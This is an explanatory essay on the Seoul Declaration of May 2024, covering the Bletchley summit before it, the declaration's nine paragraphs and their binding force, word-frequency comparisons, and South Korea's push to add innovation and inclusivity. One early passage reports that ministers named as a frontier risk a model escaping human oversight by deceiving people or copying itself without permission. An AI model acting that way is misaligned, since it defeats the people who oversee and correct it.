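# The Seoul Declaration and the "safe, innovative and inclusive" framing of AI governance

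## What was the Seoul Declaration, and what came before it?

The Seoul Declaration is a nine-paragraph statement on AI governance. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted it on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK Government published the text as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In it, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and wanted international discussions of AI governance to cover all three.

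The Seoul summit was the second in a series. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, dealt mainly with the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Later summits were held in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is to host the next one in Geneva in June 2027.

### Frontier AI and the bodies that test it

The governments at Bletchley called the systems that worried them frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, together with some narrower systems that could be dangerous in one field. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow one does a single job, such as predicting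 the shape of a protein. The definition includes no model size or test score, so the systems it covers change as AI advances, and those that were the most advanced in 2023 have long since fallen behind.

The governments at Bletchley wrote that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in two ways. People could misuse them on purpose, with cybersecurity and biotechnology the areas of most concern, or a system could act in ways its makers did not intend and could not control. Six months later, ministers in Seoul gave more specific cases: a model that helps a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Frontier risk is a short name for harm of this kind. It does not include the harms of everyday AI use, such as biased decisions about jobs or housing, which the Bletchley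 governments also acknowledged.

To judge frontier risk for itself, a government needs people who can test AI models, and an AI safety institute is a public body that employs them. The UK launched the first one at Bletchley. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, listed its functions as testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments and other bodies. The institute began with £100 million. By the time of the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had also set up institutes, according to the UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

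### The Bletchley summit

About 150 ministers, heads of government, company executives, academics and members of civil society groups met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK had called the meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Four of the meeting's five objectives concerned the risks of frontier AI and what governments and companies should do about them. The fifth was to show that safe development would let people use AI for good.

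On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and the leading developers agreed a plan for testing new models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments in that group, and they are the same ten countries and the EU that later adopted the Seoul Declaration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing frontier AI, describes these as "twin tracks", a large one that includes China and a small one of US allies. The Seoul Declaration has fewer signatories because it came from the smaller track, not because the other Bletchley countries had withdrawn.

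The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it, and an interim version came out just before the Seoul summit. Seven companies had published their safety policies in the days before the Bletchley meeting. Participants left harder proposals for later summits. Some thought governments would eventually have to give the companies' voluntary promises a legal basis. Another proposal was to require developers of certain models to prove them safe before release, and to presume the models dangerous until then.

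Several international bodies were already working on AI governance before Bletchley. The OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and its principles had shaped those of the G20. UNESCO had a recommendation on the ethics of AI, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the UN had just formed an advisory body. The Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 group of large democracies had produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, was the closest to Bletchley in subject. But China does not belong to the G7, and Bletchley stood out because it brought the United States, China and the main developers to one meeting about a narrow and alarming subject. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the summits as a new kind of forum, in which a country's part depends on its standing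 and interest in AI and generally not on its region. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote that Bletchley marked a shift in policy circles from "AI ethics" to AI safety.

### Two days in Seoul

The UK had announced that South Korea would co-host the follow-up, a "mini virtual summit", within six months and that France would hold the next full meeting. The chair's summary at the time called both meetings AI Safety Summits, but neither host kept the name.

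President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK co-chaired the leaders' ninety-minute video meeting on the evening of 21 May. The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the session as "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". Participants included Emmanuel Macron, Olaf Scholz, Giorgia Meloni, Fumio Kishida, Justin Trudeau, US Vice President Kamala Harris, and the heads of the UN and the OECD. Company chiefs also attended, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Some participants were to report on how they had kept their Bletchley promises. Yoon told the meeting that its purpose was "to expand the scope of our discussion to include AI innovation and inclusivity", according to the translation in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*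 (2024).

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Statement of Intent on cooperation in the science of AI safety. On the same day, the two host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. Yoon later argued that Seoul had raised a ministerial agreement to the level of leaders, and his office spoke of the first agreement among heads of state, as the Asia Business Daily reported in *President Yoon*. However, leaders of the same governments had already backed the testing plan at Bletchley, although the UK published it as a chair's statement, not a declaration in their names.

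Ministers met in person the next afternoon at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, led by Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary. The first session covered AI safety and the work of the new institutes, and the second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs, disinformation and bias. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed the Ministerial Statement. Chinese representatives joined the safety discussion, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China as a signatory. The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* participants list (2024) names only twenty governments and omits eight signatories, including Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, so either the list is incomplete or some governments signed without taking part.

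South Korea held a separate event, the AI Global Forum, in the same building on the same day. The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, said in his *Opening Remarks* (2024) that it should serve as a platform for many kinds of participants, because policy-makers could not handle generative AI alone. One session dealt with digital rights in an inclusive society. Allen and Adamson wrote that, in practice, most of the people at the forum were also at the summit. The forum's main product was the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a second set of voluntary promises by companies.

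| Document | Date and occasion | Who stood behind it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, with the Statement of Intent as its annex | 21 May, leaders' session | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals; in the annex, the ambition to build an international network for AI safety science |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May, announcement by the UK and South Korea | 16 companies; others joined by February 2025 | A promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit |
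| Ministerial Statement | 22 May, ministers' session | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Plans under each of the three goals, including work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May, AI Global Forum | 14 companies; Cisco joined in August 2024 | Promises on responsible development, innovation and equitable benefits |

The pledge and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easy to confuse because eight companies signed both: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics. The other six original signatories of the pledge were Adobe, Salesforce and the Korean firms Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI accepted the commitments but not the pledge.

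The pledge has three parts, one for each goal of the declaration. The full text appears in the "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). In the first part, "Ensuring responsible development and use of AI", the companies promised to look for weaknesses in their systems, monitor safety incidents and, "where appropriate", consider the results of outside tests. In the second, "Pursuing sustainable development and innovation in AI", they promised to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, work with small firms and train people. In the last, "Ensuring the equitable benefits of AI for all", they promised to support wider access to computing power and launch services for vulnerable groups.

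The pledge has no deadline and requires no company to publish anything, so it is hard to see how anyone could catch a company breaking most of it. A leading developer would have kept investing in state-of-the-art models anyway. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by contrast, gave companies a deadline for delivering a document (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy texts). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, calls those commitments the most significant result of the summit. Allen and Adamson gave more weight to the spread of safety institutes and their agreement to work together.

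### What a declaration without legal force can do

The Seoul Declaration is a statement of what a group of governments wanted at the time, not a treaty. The leaders "recognize", "support", "call for" and "aim", but they do not bind themselves to any measurable act, set aside money or provide a penalty.

A declaration by leaders can still direct the work of ministers and officials. In Seoul, less than a day later, the ministers arranged their own statement under the headings of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Lee then announced that 27 nations and the EU had established these as the goals of AI governance. Other people can also cite the declaration's wording. The companies behind the business pledge affirmed "the values of Safety, Innovation, and Inclusivity" and named the Seoul Declaration as their source.

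A declaration can also give officials authority to start something. In the Statement of Intent, the leaders expressed an ambition to build an international network. Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched one in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes mission statement (2024) described their work as "affirming and building on" the Seoul text. The founding members included Kenya, which had no part in the Seoul Declaration, but not Germany or Italy, which had adopted it. It is uncertain how much the leaders' statement contributed to the launch. Tom Ramage of the Korea Economic Institute of America noted in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that the US commerce secretary announced plans for the San Francisco meeting on the first day of the summit. The governments were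 probably already going to cooperate in some form, and the Statement of Intent gave them a common text for doing so.

A declaration cannot make anyone act. The big developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but nobody could compel them to. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four had not given the UK's institute that access, as Computer Weekly recalled in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A declaration also does not bind later governments, and Sunak, who co-chaired the leaders' session, was out of office by July.

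Because the Seoul Declaration had so little force, it matters mostly for the direction it set for later summits, and people disagree about that direction. Supporters of the wider agenda argue that adding innovation and inclusivity gave more countries a reason to take part, which made the summits more legitimate. Critics argue that other forums already covered those subjects, and that adding them drew the summits away from the frontier risks that had set Bletchley apart.

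## What does the declaration say, and what did it change?

The Seoul Declaration is 682 words long without its annex, and most of it concerns AI in general. In the text the UK Government published, the leaders mentioned frontier AI in a single 22-word sentence. They discussed safety research mostly in the annex.

### The nine paragraphs

Paragraph 1 names the signatories, who declare their "common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue on AI. In paragraph 2, they say that the three goals are interrelated and belong together in international discussions of AI governance, which includes discussions at the UN or the G7 as much as at the summits. The leaders do not define the goals, rank them or explain how any of them depends on the others, so the text doesn't help a government decide whether to delay a product for more tests. They come closest to an argument in the annex, where they call safety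 "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation".

In paragraph 3, the leaders wanted governance frameworks to be interoperable, which means, roughly, that different countries' rules fit together. A company that has documented its model for one regulator could then reuse the work for another. The leaders wanted this "in line with a risk-based approach", in which rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. They also said they were still working to put the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct into practice. They then recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, without saying what those organisations are responsible for, and noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In diplomatic writing, "noting" a document means recording that it exists, which is weaker than approving it.

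In paragraph 4, the leaders supported existing efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". The list is broad enough for a government with no safety institute to count its regulator instead. The leaders also said they would strive to promote cooperation on safety research and to share good practice, and they welcomed the annex.

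In paragraph 5, the leaders called for more international cooperation on the three goals to address the world's greatest challenges, to protect democratic values, the rule of law, human rights and privacy, and to bridge "AI and digital divides between and within countries". A digital divide is a gap between people who have the technology and skills they need and people who do not. The cooperation is also meant to support practical uses of AI, including ones that advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and education. The leaders did not say who would pay for this, or whether the countries that are behind mainly lack chips, electricity, data or trained people.

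In paragraph 6, the leaders advocated governance frameworks that promote social, cultural, linguistic and gender diversity, and that make AI systems and their infrastructure environmentally sustainable throughout their life cycle. The sentence on sustainability covers "commercially and publicly available AI systems", which, read literally, leaves out military systems and any model that a company keeps for its own use. The leaders also wanted a "virtuous cycle" between human creativity and AI. The phrase may allude to the dispute between artists and AI companies over training data, but the leaders did not mention copyright, though their ministers did the next day.

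Paragraph 7 is about who takes part in governing AI. The leaders affirmed the importance of collaboration among governments, companies, academia and civil society. They also observed that AI will affect all states, and promised to bring "a wide range of international stakeholders" into conversations about governing it. They did not say which stakeholders, how many or in which conversations, and the promise does not extend to decisions, so inviting stakeholders to a side event would arguably fulfil it.

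Paragraph 8 is 147 words long, more than a fifth of the declaration. In it, the leaders aimed to cooperate through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had launched. They welcomed the OECD's updated AI principles and a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and looked forward to the report of the UN's advisory body. The list does not include the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched in October 2023. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a review of policy and technology for generative AI, China intended the initiative partly as an alternative to the American path. Its omission is unsurprising, since none of the Seoul leaders represented China.

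In paragraph 9, the leaders valued the summits as a forum for all three goals and looked forward to meeting again in France. The governments at Bletchley had expected "future international AI Safety Summits", but the Seoul leaders wrote of "AI Summit dialogues" and called the next meeting the AI Action Summit, the name France had chosen.

### Which verbs commit anyone to anything

None of these texts is legally binding. Australia, one of the ten countries, calls such a text an "instrument of less-than-treaty status". *Australia's practice concluding less than treaty status instruments*, guidance from its foreign ministry (DFAT), defines this as an instrument that carries a political commitment without creating legal rights or obligations, and includes joint communiqués among the examples.

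Drafters signal this status through their choice of words. According to the US government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, American officials keep "shall" and "agree" for texts they intend to be legally binding. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, the treaty lawyer Jeremy Hill (2024) set out pairs of terms for government lawyers, in which the "parties" to a treaty "shall" do things and the "participants" in a non-binding text "will" do them. The Seoul Declaration follows this convention, calling its signatories "participants" and using neither "shall" nor "agree". In ordinary English, "will" is the declaration's strongest promise, but a treaty lawyer reads it as a sign that the text is not legally binding.

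Political promises can still be stronger or weaker. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored governments on their G7 promises since 1996. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment as a discrete, precise and collective promise of future action, with a verb that binds the members politically. It sorts verbs into those that normally make a commitment, those that sometimes do and those that do not. The manual covers the G7, the G20 and BRICS, not the AI summits, but the diplomatic vocabulary is the same.

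| Paragraph | Verb | What it applies to | Standing under the Toronto lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | affirm | "common dedication" to cooperation | General aspiration, no commitment |
| 2 | recognize | The three goals as interrelated | No commitment |
| 3 | recognise the importance of; note | Interoperable rules; the companies' promises | No commitment |
| 3 | continue to | Support for the Hiroshima code | Commitment, but a weak one, since it repeats an earlier one |
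| 4 | support | Existing efforts to build safety institutes | Commitment when the object is an institution's efforts |
| 4 | strive to | Cooperation on safety research | Strong verb |
| 5 | call for | More international cooperation | Close to "call on", which usually makes no commitment |
| 6 | advocate; should | Governance frameworks | "Advocate" makes none; "should" sometimes does |
| 7 | will | Including a wide range of stakeholders | Strong verb |
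| 8 | aim to | Work with other forums | Not on the lists; close to "intend to", which makes a commitment |
| 9 | look forward to | The summit in France | No commitment |

The sentence that established the three goals therefore contains no commitment, and neither does the one on frontier AI. The passages with stronger verbs concern how governments work together: research cooperation, contact with other forums and a wider range of participants. Even these would have difficulty meeting the manual's standard of precision, because the leaders set no number, deadline or responsible body. An assessor could check whether later summits invited more people, but would have to decide how many more is enough.

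Some evidence suggests that verbs matter in practice. According to the manual, John Kirton and Jessica Rapson coded more than 200 G20 commitments in 2020 and found that the strength of the verb predicted compliance better than any of the other causes they tested. In a smaller sample from the G7's 1996 summit, compliance averaged 78 per cent on 12 commitments that the manual treats as ambitious, with verbs that bind members to do more than before, and 60 per cent on nine weaker ones. This does not prove that strong verbs make governments act, because leaders may keep them for things they already mean to do. In either case, a weak verb such as "recognize" suggests that compliance will be lower.

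### The annex

The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), deals only with research and testing, and it comes closer than the declaration to describing what officials would do.

The signatories began by calling for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" on AI safety. They planned to use shared assessments, such as the scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, to align their policies "where appropriate", and they wanted their technical methods to be complementary and interoperable. Compatible methods matter in practice. Suppose two safety institutes test the same model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. If they ask different questions, allow different numbers of attempts and give the model different tools, they may reach different conclusions, and neither government can rely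 on the other's result.

The annex then has a list of steps that the governments "may" take:

- share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitor AI harms and safety incidents
- exchange tests and data sets, or create them together
- set up shared technical resources
- promote research security, which means protecting sensitive work from theft or misuse

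The next sentence is firmer than the one with "may". In it, the leaders "intend to coordinate" their efforts, including by setting priorities and reporting progress. "Intend to" counts as a commitment verb in the Toronto manual, so this part of the annex is a stronger political commitment than paragraph 2 of the declaration.

The declaration ends with the leaders' "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. They did not name the partners, the host, a budget or a starting date. News reports made this sound more definite. China Daily (2024) reported a new agreement between the ten countries and the EU to launch a network, and the headline of the UK's own announcement had said much the same. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* quotes Michelle Donelan describing "a global network", but the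 leaders had written "international", and "key partners" suggests a much smaller group. The network was still an ambition on 21 May, though one did follow in November.

In the opening paragraph of the annex, the leaders acknowledged their earlier statement on safety testing from Bletchley. That statement, as published by the UK Government, was clearer about the purpose of testing. Tests were to look for harmful capabilities, above all in areas such as national security, both before and after a model's release. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluations happened, and planned to share results with other countries where a model would be in use. The annex doesn't specify when to test or which capabilities to look for. It commends work to advance safety for "commercially and publicly available" systems, a description that fits poorly with testing before release.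 However, by acknowledging the earlier statement the leaders at least did not drop it, and the annex added incident monitoring and shared technical resources.

### What the leaders kept from Bletchley and what they left out

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first summit, already covered AI's benefits. The text published by the UK Government opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and mentions health, education, food security, clean energy and the Sustainable Development Goals before the word "risk" first appears, in the third paragraph, more than 200 words in. This does not support the description people sometimes give, that the first summit was about danger and the second added the benefits.

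The Bletchley Declaration also covered innovation and inclusion. The governments asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that "maximises the benefits" while taking account of the risks. They wanted AI's opportunities used "in an inclusive manner in our countries and globally", noted the importance of bridging the digital divide, and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

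The Seoul summit made inclusivity a goal, yet the Bletchley text is, oddly, more inclusive in two places. The Seoul Declaration drops the phrase "developing countries" and refers only to divides "between and within countries". The Bletchley governments also resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", while the Seoul leaders wrote of a network of key partners. These networks were not quite the same, since the first was meant to include research of every kind and the second grew out of the work of government institutes.

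The Seoul Declaration treats innovation and inclusion as goals on the same level as safety. At Bletchley, they had described the world that safe AI would make possible, or how governments should cooperate. The three appear together five times in the Seoul text, in paragraphs 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, always with safety first. Seoul also added references to democracy, the rule of law, and the energy and resources that AI consumes. The Bletchley text mentions human rights but not democracy or the rule of law, and it mentions the climate only as something AI could help with. The references to democratic values may reflect the smaller group in Seoul. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had been at Bletchley, and it is hard to imagine all three accepting that language.

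The Seoul Declaration omits the Bletchley Declaration's account of frontier risk. In a 181-word paragraph, the Bletchley governments had defined frontier AI and warned of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. They also worried that frontier systems could make disinformation worse. They admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict, and they called a better understanding of the risks "especially urgent".

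In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders referred to "the broad range of risks from AI" and to "benefits and risks", but they named no specific danger. The declaration does not contain the words "catastrophic", "misuse", "control", "urgent" or "harm". Its annex mentions "AI harms" once and models' risks once, also without an example.

The passage on developers also shrank. At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and had named testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed that phrase and noted that these developers were mostly well-resourced technology companies. In Seoul it became a "particular responsibility", with no mention of testing, though the leaders extended it to organisations that deploy frontier AI as well as those that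 develop it. They may have felt less need to spell out the duty because they could point to the companies' own commitments, which had not existed in November.

The Seoul Declaration also used softer verbs. The Bletchley governments "resolved to" do something four times: to work together inclusively, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risk, to support the research network, and to keep up a global dialogue and safety research. The Seoul leaders did not use the verb. But the Bletchley governments had qualified their commitments too, using "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. They would identify frontier risks, understand them "and as appropriate act", which allowed a country that never acted to say that action had not been appropriate.

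The missing paragraph matters less if the declaration is read as a follow-up, since a follow-up did not need to repeat everything. The leaders said they were building on Bletchley, and nothing in their text withdraws the earlier warning. The ministers' statement of the next day, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces beside the leaders' texts, does name severe risks. The omission matters more if the declaration is read as a statement of what the summits were for. *Securing the Future of GenAI* compared the Bletchley Declaration with other international AI texts of its day and found that it stood out for its emphasis on the risks of frontier AI, whereas someone who read only the Seoul Declaration could take it for an OECD or G7 text.

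Some experts on the summits saw a smaller shift. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) distinguished three possible scopes for the meetings, which were the governance of advanced AI alone, advanced AI plus its opportunities, and advanced AI plus other topics. They found precedents for the second in the Seoul summit. That scope fits the summit as a whole, which included company commitments and a ministers' session on safety, better than it fits the leaders' declaration. The declaration also covers gender diversity, privacy and the digital divide, which are not opportunities specific to advanced AI, and its paragraphs 5 and 6 apply to AI of every kind. On wording alone, the declaration is closer to the widest scope, which Velasco and colleagues associated with the next summit, in Paris.

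### Counting the words

Counting words is a crude way to check this impression, but anyone can repeat it. The count covers the nine numbered paragraphs of the Seoul Declaration and the body of the Bletchley Declaration, excluding the title, the list of countries and the note below it. A hyphenated word, a number or an abbreviation counts as one word. Any word that contains "risk", "frontier", "safety", "innovat" or "inclusi" is a hit, so "risk-based" and "pro-innovation" count, but "safe", "include" and "including" do not. Words in the names of documents and events count too.

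Because the texts differ in length, the fair comparison is hits per 1,000 words. "Risk" has 4 hits in the Seoul declaration's 682 words, or 5.9 per 1,000. The last column covers the declaration and its annex together, which total 1,113 words, almost exactly the length of the Bletchley text.

| Word | Bletchley Declaration (1,135 words): hits, rate | Seoul Declaration (682 words): hits, rate | Seoul Declaration with annex (1,113 words): hits, rate |
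|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 18, 15.9 | 4, 5.9 | 5, 4.5 |
| frontier | 8, 7.0 | 2, 2.9 | 2, 1.8 |
| safety | 12, 10.6 | 8, 11.7 | 22, 19.8 |
| innovat- | 2, 1.8 | 5, 7.3 | 7, 6.3 |
| inclusi- | 6, 5.3 | 5, 7.3 | 5, 4.5 |

The clearest result is the fall in "risk", whose rate drops by almost two-thirds. Excluding "risk-based" would make the drop larger, because that term accounts for two of the four uses in the Seoul text and describes a style of regulation rather than a danger. Words beginning with "innovat-" become about four times as frequent. Both results hold with or without the annex.

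The word "safety" is nearly twice as frequent in the Seoul Declaration and its annex as in the Bletchley Declaration, which suggests that the leaders had not lost interest in it. But in the annex it mostly appears in phrases such as "the science of AI safety" and "AI Safety Institutes", where it refers to a field of research and the bodies that work in it. The Seoul leaders wrote less than the Bletchley governments about what could go wrong and more about the people who would study it. That is a plausible change for a second meeting, since some of the institutes existed by then.

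The smaller differences are fragile. One more "frontier" in the Seoul Declaration would have raised its rate from 2.9 to 4.4. Without the annex, the result for "safety" depends entirely on whether names are counted. Three of Seoul's eight hits are in names, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as is one of Bletchley's twelve. Excluding these gives rates of 7.3 for Seoul and 9.7 for Bletchley, which reverses the order. Including the annex also reverses the result for "inclusi-", because the leaders did not use the word in the annex.

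Counting words also doesn't distinguish a slogan from a plan. In the Seoul Declaration, words beginning with "innovat-" and "inclusi-" appear only as part of the three-goal formula, whereas the Bletchley Declaration applies "inclusive" to growth, AI, a research network and a global dialogue. The counts also miss ideas expressed in other words, such as "catastrophic harm" in one text and "digital divides" in the other.

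The choice of documents may matter more than any of these rules. The leaders of ten countries and the EU wrote the Seoul Declaration, while a group of 28 countries and the EU wrote the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is closer to the Bletchley Declaration in membership, and it uses "frontier" 13 times. The count for the Seoul Declaration is evidence of what the leaders chose to include, but not of why they chose it or what their governments did afterwards.

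## Why were innovation and inclusivity added?

South Korea had been promoting most of the ideas behind the wider agenda since September 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit. President Yoon had made rules for the digital world a theme of his speeches abroad. The three goals of the Seoul Declaration closely resemble five principles his government published in September 2023. The UK had its own reasons to accept the three goals.

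### Yoon's digital diplomacy

*Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum* launched the New York Initiative in September 2022, four months after Yoon took office. He called for a "new level of digital order" based on freedom, solidarity and human rights. He wanted everyone to have equal access to digital data and warned against a wider digital divide between nations. He also promised that South Korea would share its achievements with developing countries. These aims are recognisably the later goal of inclusivity, and he set them out two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Innovation was not yet among his principles, and he mentioned AI only once, to predict that people would live alongside it.

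President Yoon Suk Yeol took a stricter position at the Sorbonne in June 2023 than he had earlier. In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum* (Yoon, 2023), he proposed an international organisation, preferably under UN leadership, to write rules of digital ethics, and called for strict sanctions against anyone who broke them.

When Yoon returned to New York University on 21 September 2023, he no longer demanded sanctions. In *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Yoon (2023) asked only for a regulatory system that "takes appropriate measures". Innovation had by then become a principle in its own right, and he added that ineffective regulations that stifled it had to be removed.

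The occasion for that speech was the Digital Bill of Rights, which the science ministry published four days later. Despite its name, it is a charter, not a law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MSIT Digital Rights Charter*, it has six chapters and 28 articles, and the government intended it as a basis for later legislation. Yoon summed up its principles as freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity.

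The Washington Times (2023) reported that South Korean officials had told foreign reporters they expected the charter to serve the world as well as their own country. In *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*, the journalist Lee listed the AI Safety Summit among the places where the government would present it. South Korea was therefore already planning to take the five principles to Bletchley before anyone announced that it would co-host the next meeting.

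| Principle in 2023 | What Yoon meant by it | Closest match in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Technology that expands human freedom and does not discriminate | No goal of its own, though the declaration mentions human rights and privacy |
| Fairness | Equal chances to compete and innovate, with benefits spread evenly | Inclusivity |
| Safety | Prompt disclosure of risks, a regulatory system, action against disinformation | Safety, with research on frontier AI added |
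| Innovation | Support for talent, research and infrastructure, and fewer ineffective rules | Innovation |
| Solidarity | Shared digital norms and help for the "Digital South", countries with little digital access | Inclusivity between countries |

Although the pairing in the last column is an interpretation, the general link to Korea's earlier initiatives is documented. In September 2024 the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) described the Seoul summit and its three principles as building on the New York Initiative and the Digital Bill of Rights. The office had an interest in making its president look consistent, but Yoon had also cited the five principles in his opening remarks at the summit.

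Safety remained a goal, but its meaning changed. Digital Watch's *South Korea’s Digital Bill of Right* summarises the charter's five articles on safety, which cover ethical development, digital risks, privacy, false information and the protection of children. None of them, in that summary, mentions frontier risk. The UK and South Korea were using the same word for rather different worries, and a goal called "safety" could cover both.

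### From Bletchley to Seoul

When Yoon addressed the Bletchley summit by video on 2 November 2023, he talked mostly about inequality and disinformation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023) quotes his warning that "the digital gap is worsening the economic gap" and that disinformation could threaten elections. He presented the five principles and asked for "fair opportunities for competition and innovation", with benefits for the whole of society. The quoted remarks don't mention frontier risk, the main subject of the meeting. He also offered to host the AI Global Forum. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*, the forum was then meant to support a new international organisation within the UN, similar to one he had proposed in Paris.

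South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT reported in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) that its delegation had used meetings at Bletchley to explain its preference for minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry, and to seek support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo. The minister, Lee Jong-ho, had promoted low-power AI chips as a way to reduce AI's electricity use and carbon emissions. The ministry also wrote of exploring "additional agenda items" for the next summit, but it still expected a modest event, held partly to discuss the agenda for the French summit.

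The agenda changed publicly in early 2024. When the UK government (2023) announced technology deals with South Korea in November 2023, the two countries were preparing to host "the next AI Safety Summit", and British ministers still used that name in a policy paper of 6 February 2024. In April, the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) called the meeting the AI Seoul Summit and promised talks on innovation and on sharing AI's benefits.

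None of these documents shows which government proposed the change, but the two ministers' statements in the April announcement are a clue. Lee hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion". His British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, wanted to "advance the global conversation on AI safety" and mentioned innovation only when complimenting South Korea on its record. Tae Yeon Eom's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, written for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, also credits South Korea with broadening the discussions. Most likely, South Korea proposed the change and the UK was content to accept it.

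### What South Korean officials said they wanted

On the eve of the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters that participants would discuss AI's "positive aspects and how AI can contribute to humanity" as well as its risks. His remarks appear in Daum News' *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. At the same briefing, Park Sang-ook, Yoon's senior secretary for science and technology, explained what the government meant by the new themes. Innovation meant a free and open environment for developing AI, and inclusivity meant closing digital divides between classes and between countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*.

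The next day, Yoon gave a reason for each goal. He said safety would protect society and preserve democracy. Innovation would bring economic growth and help with problems such as climate change, and it required "free and open research and development". Inclusivity would let everyone benefit "regardless of where they live and how much they earn". He also argued that AI progress could not be sustained without inclusivity, because inclusivity was how the benefits would reach future generations, but he did not explain the connection.

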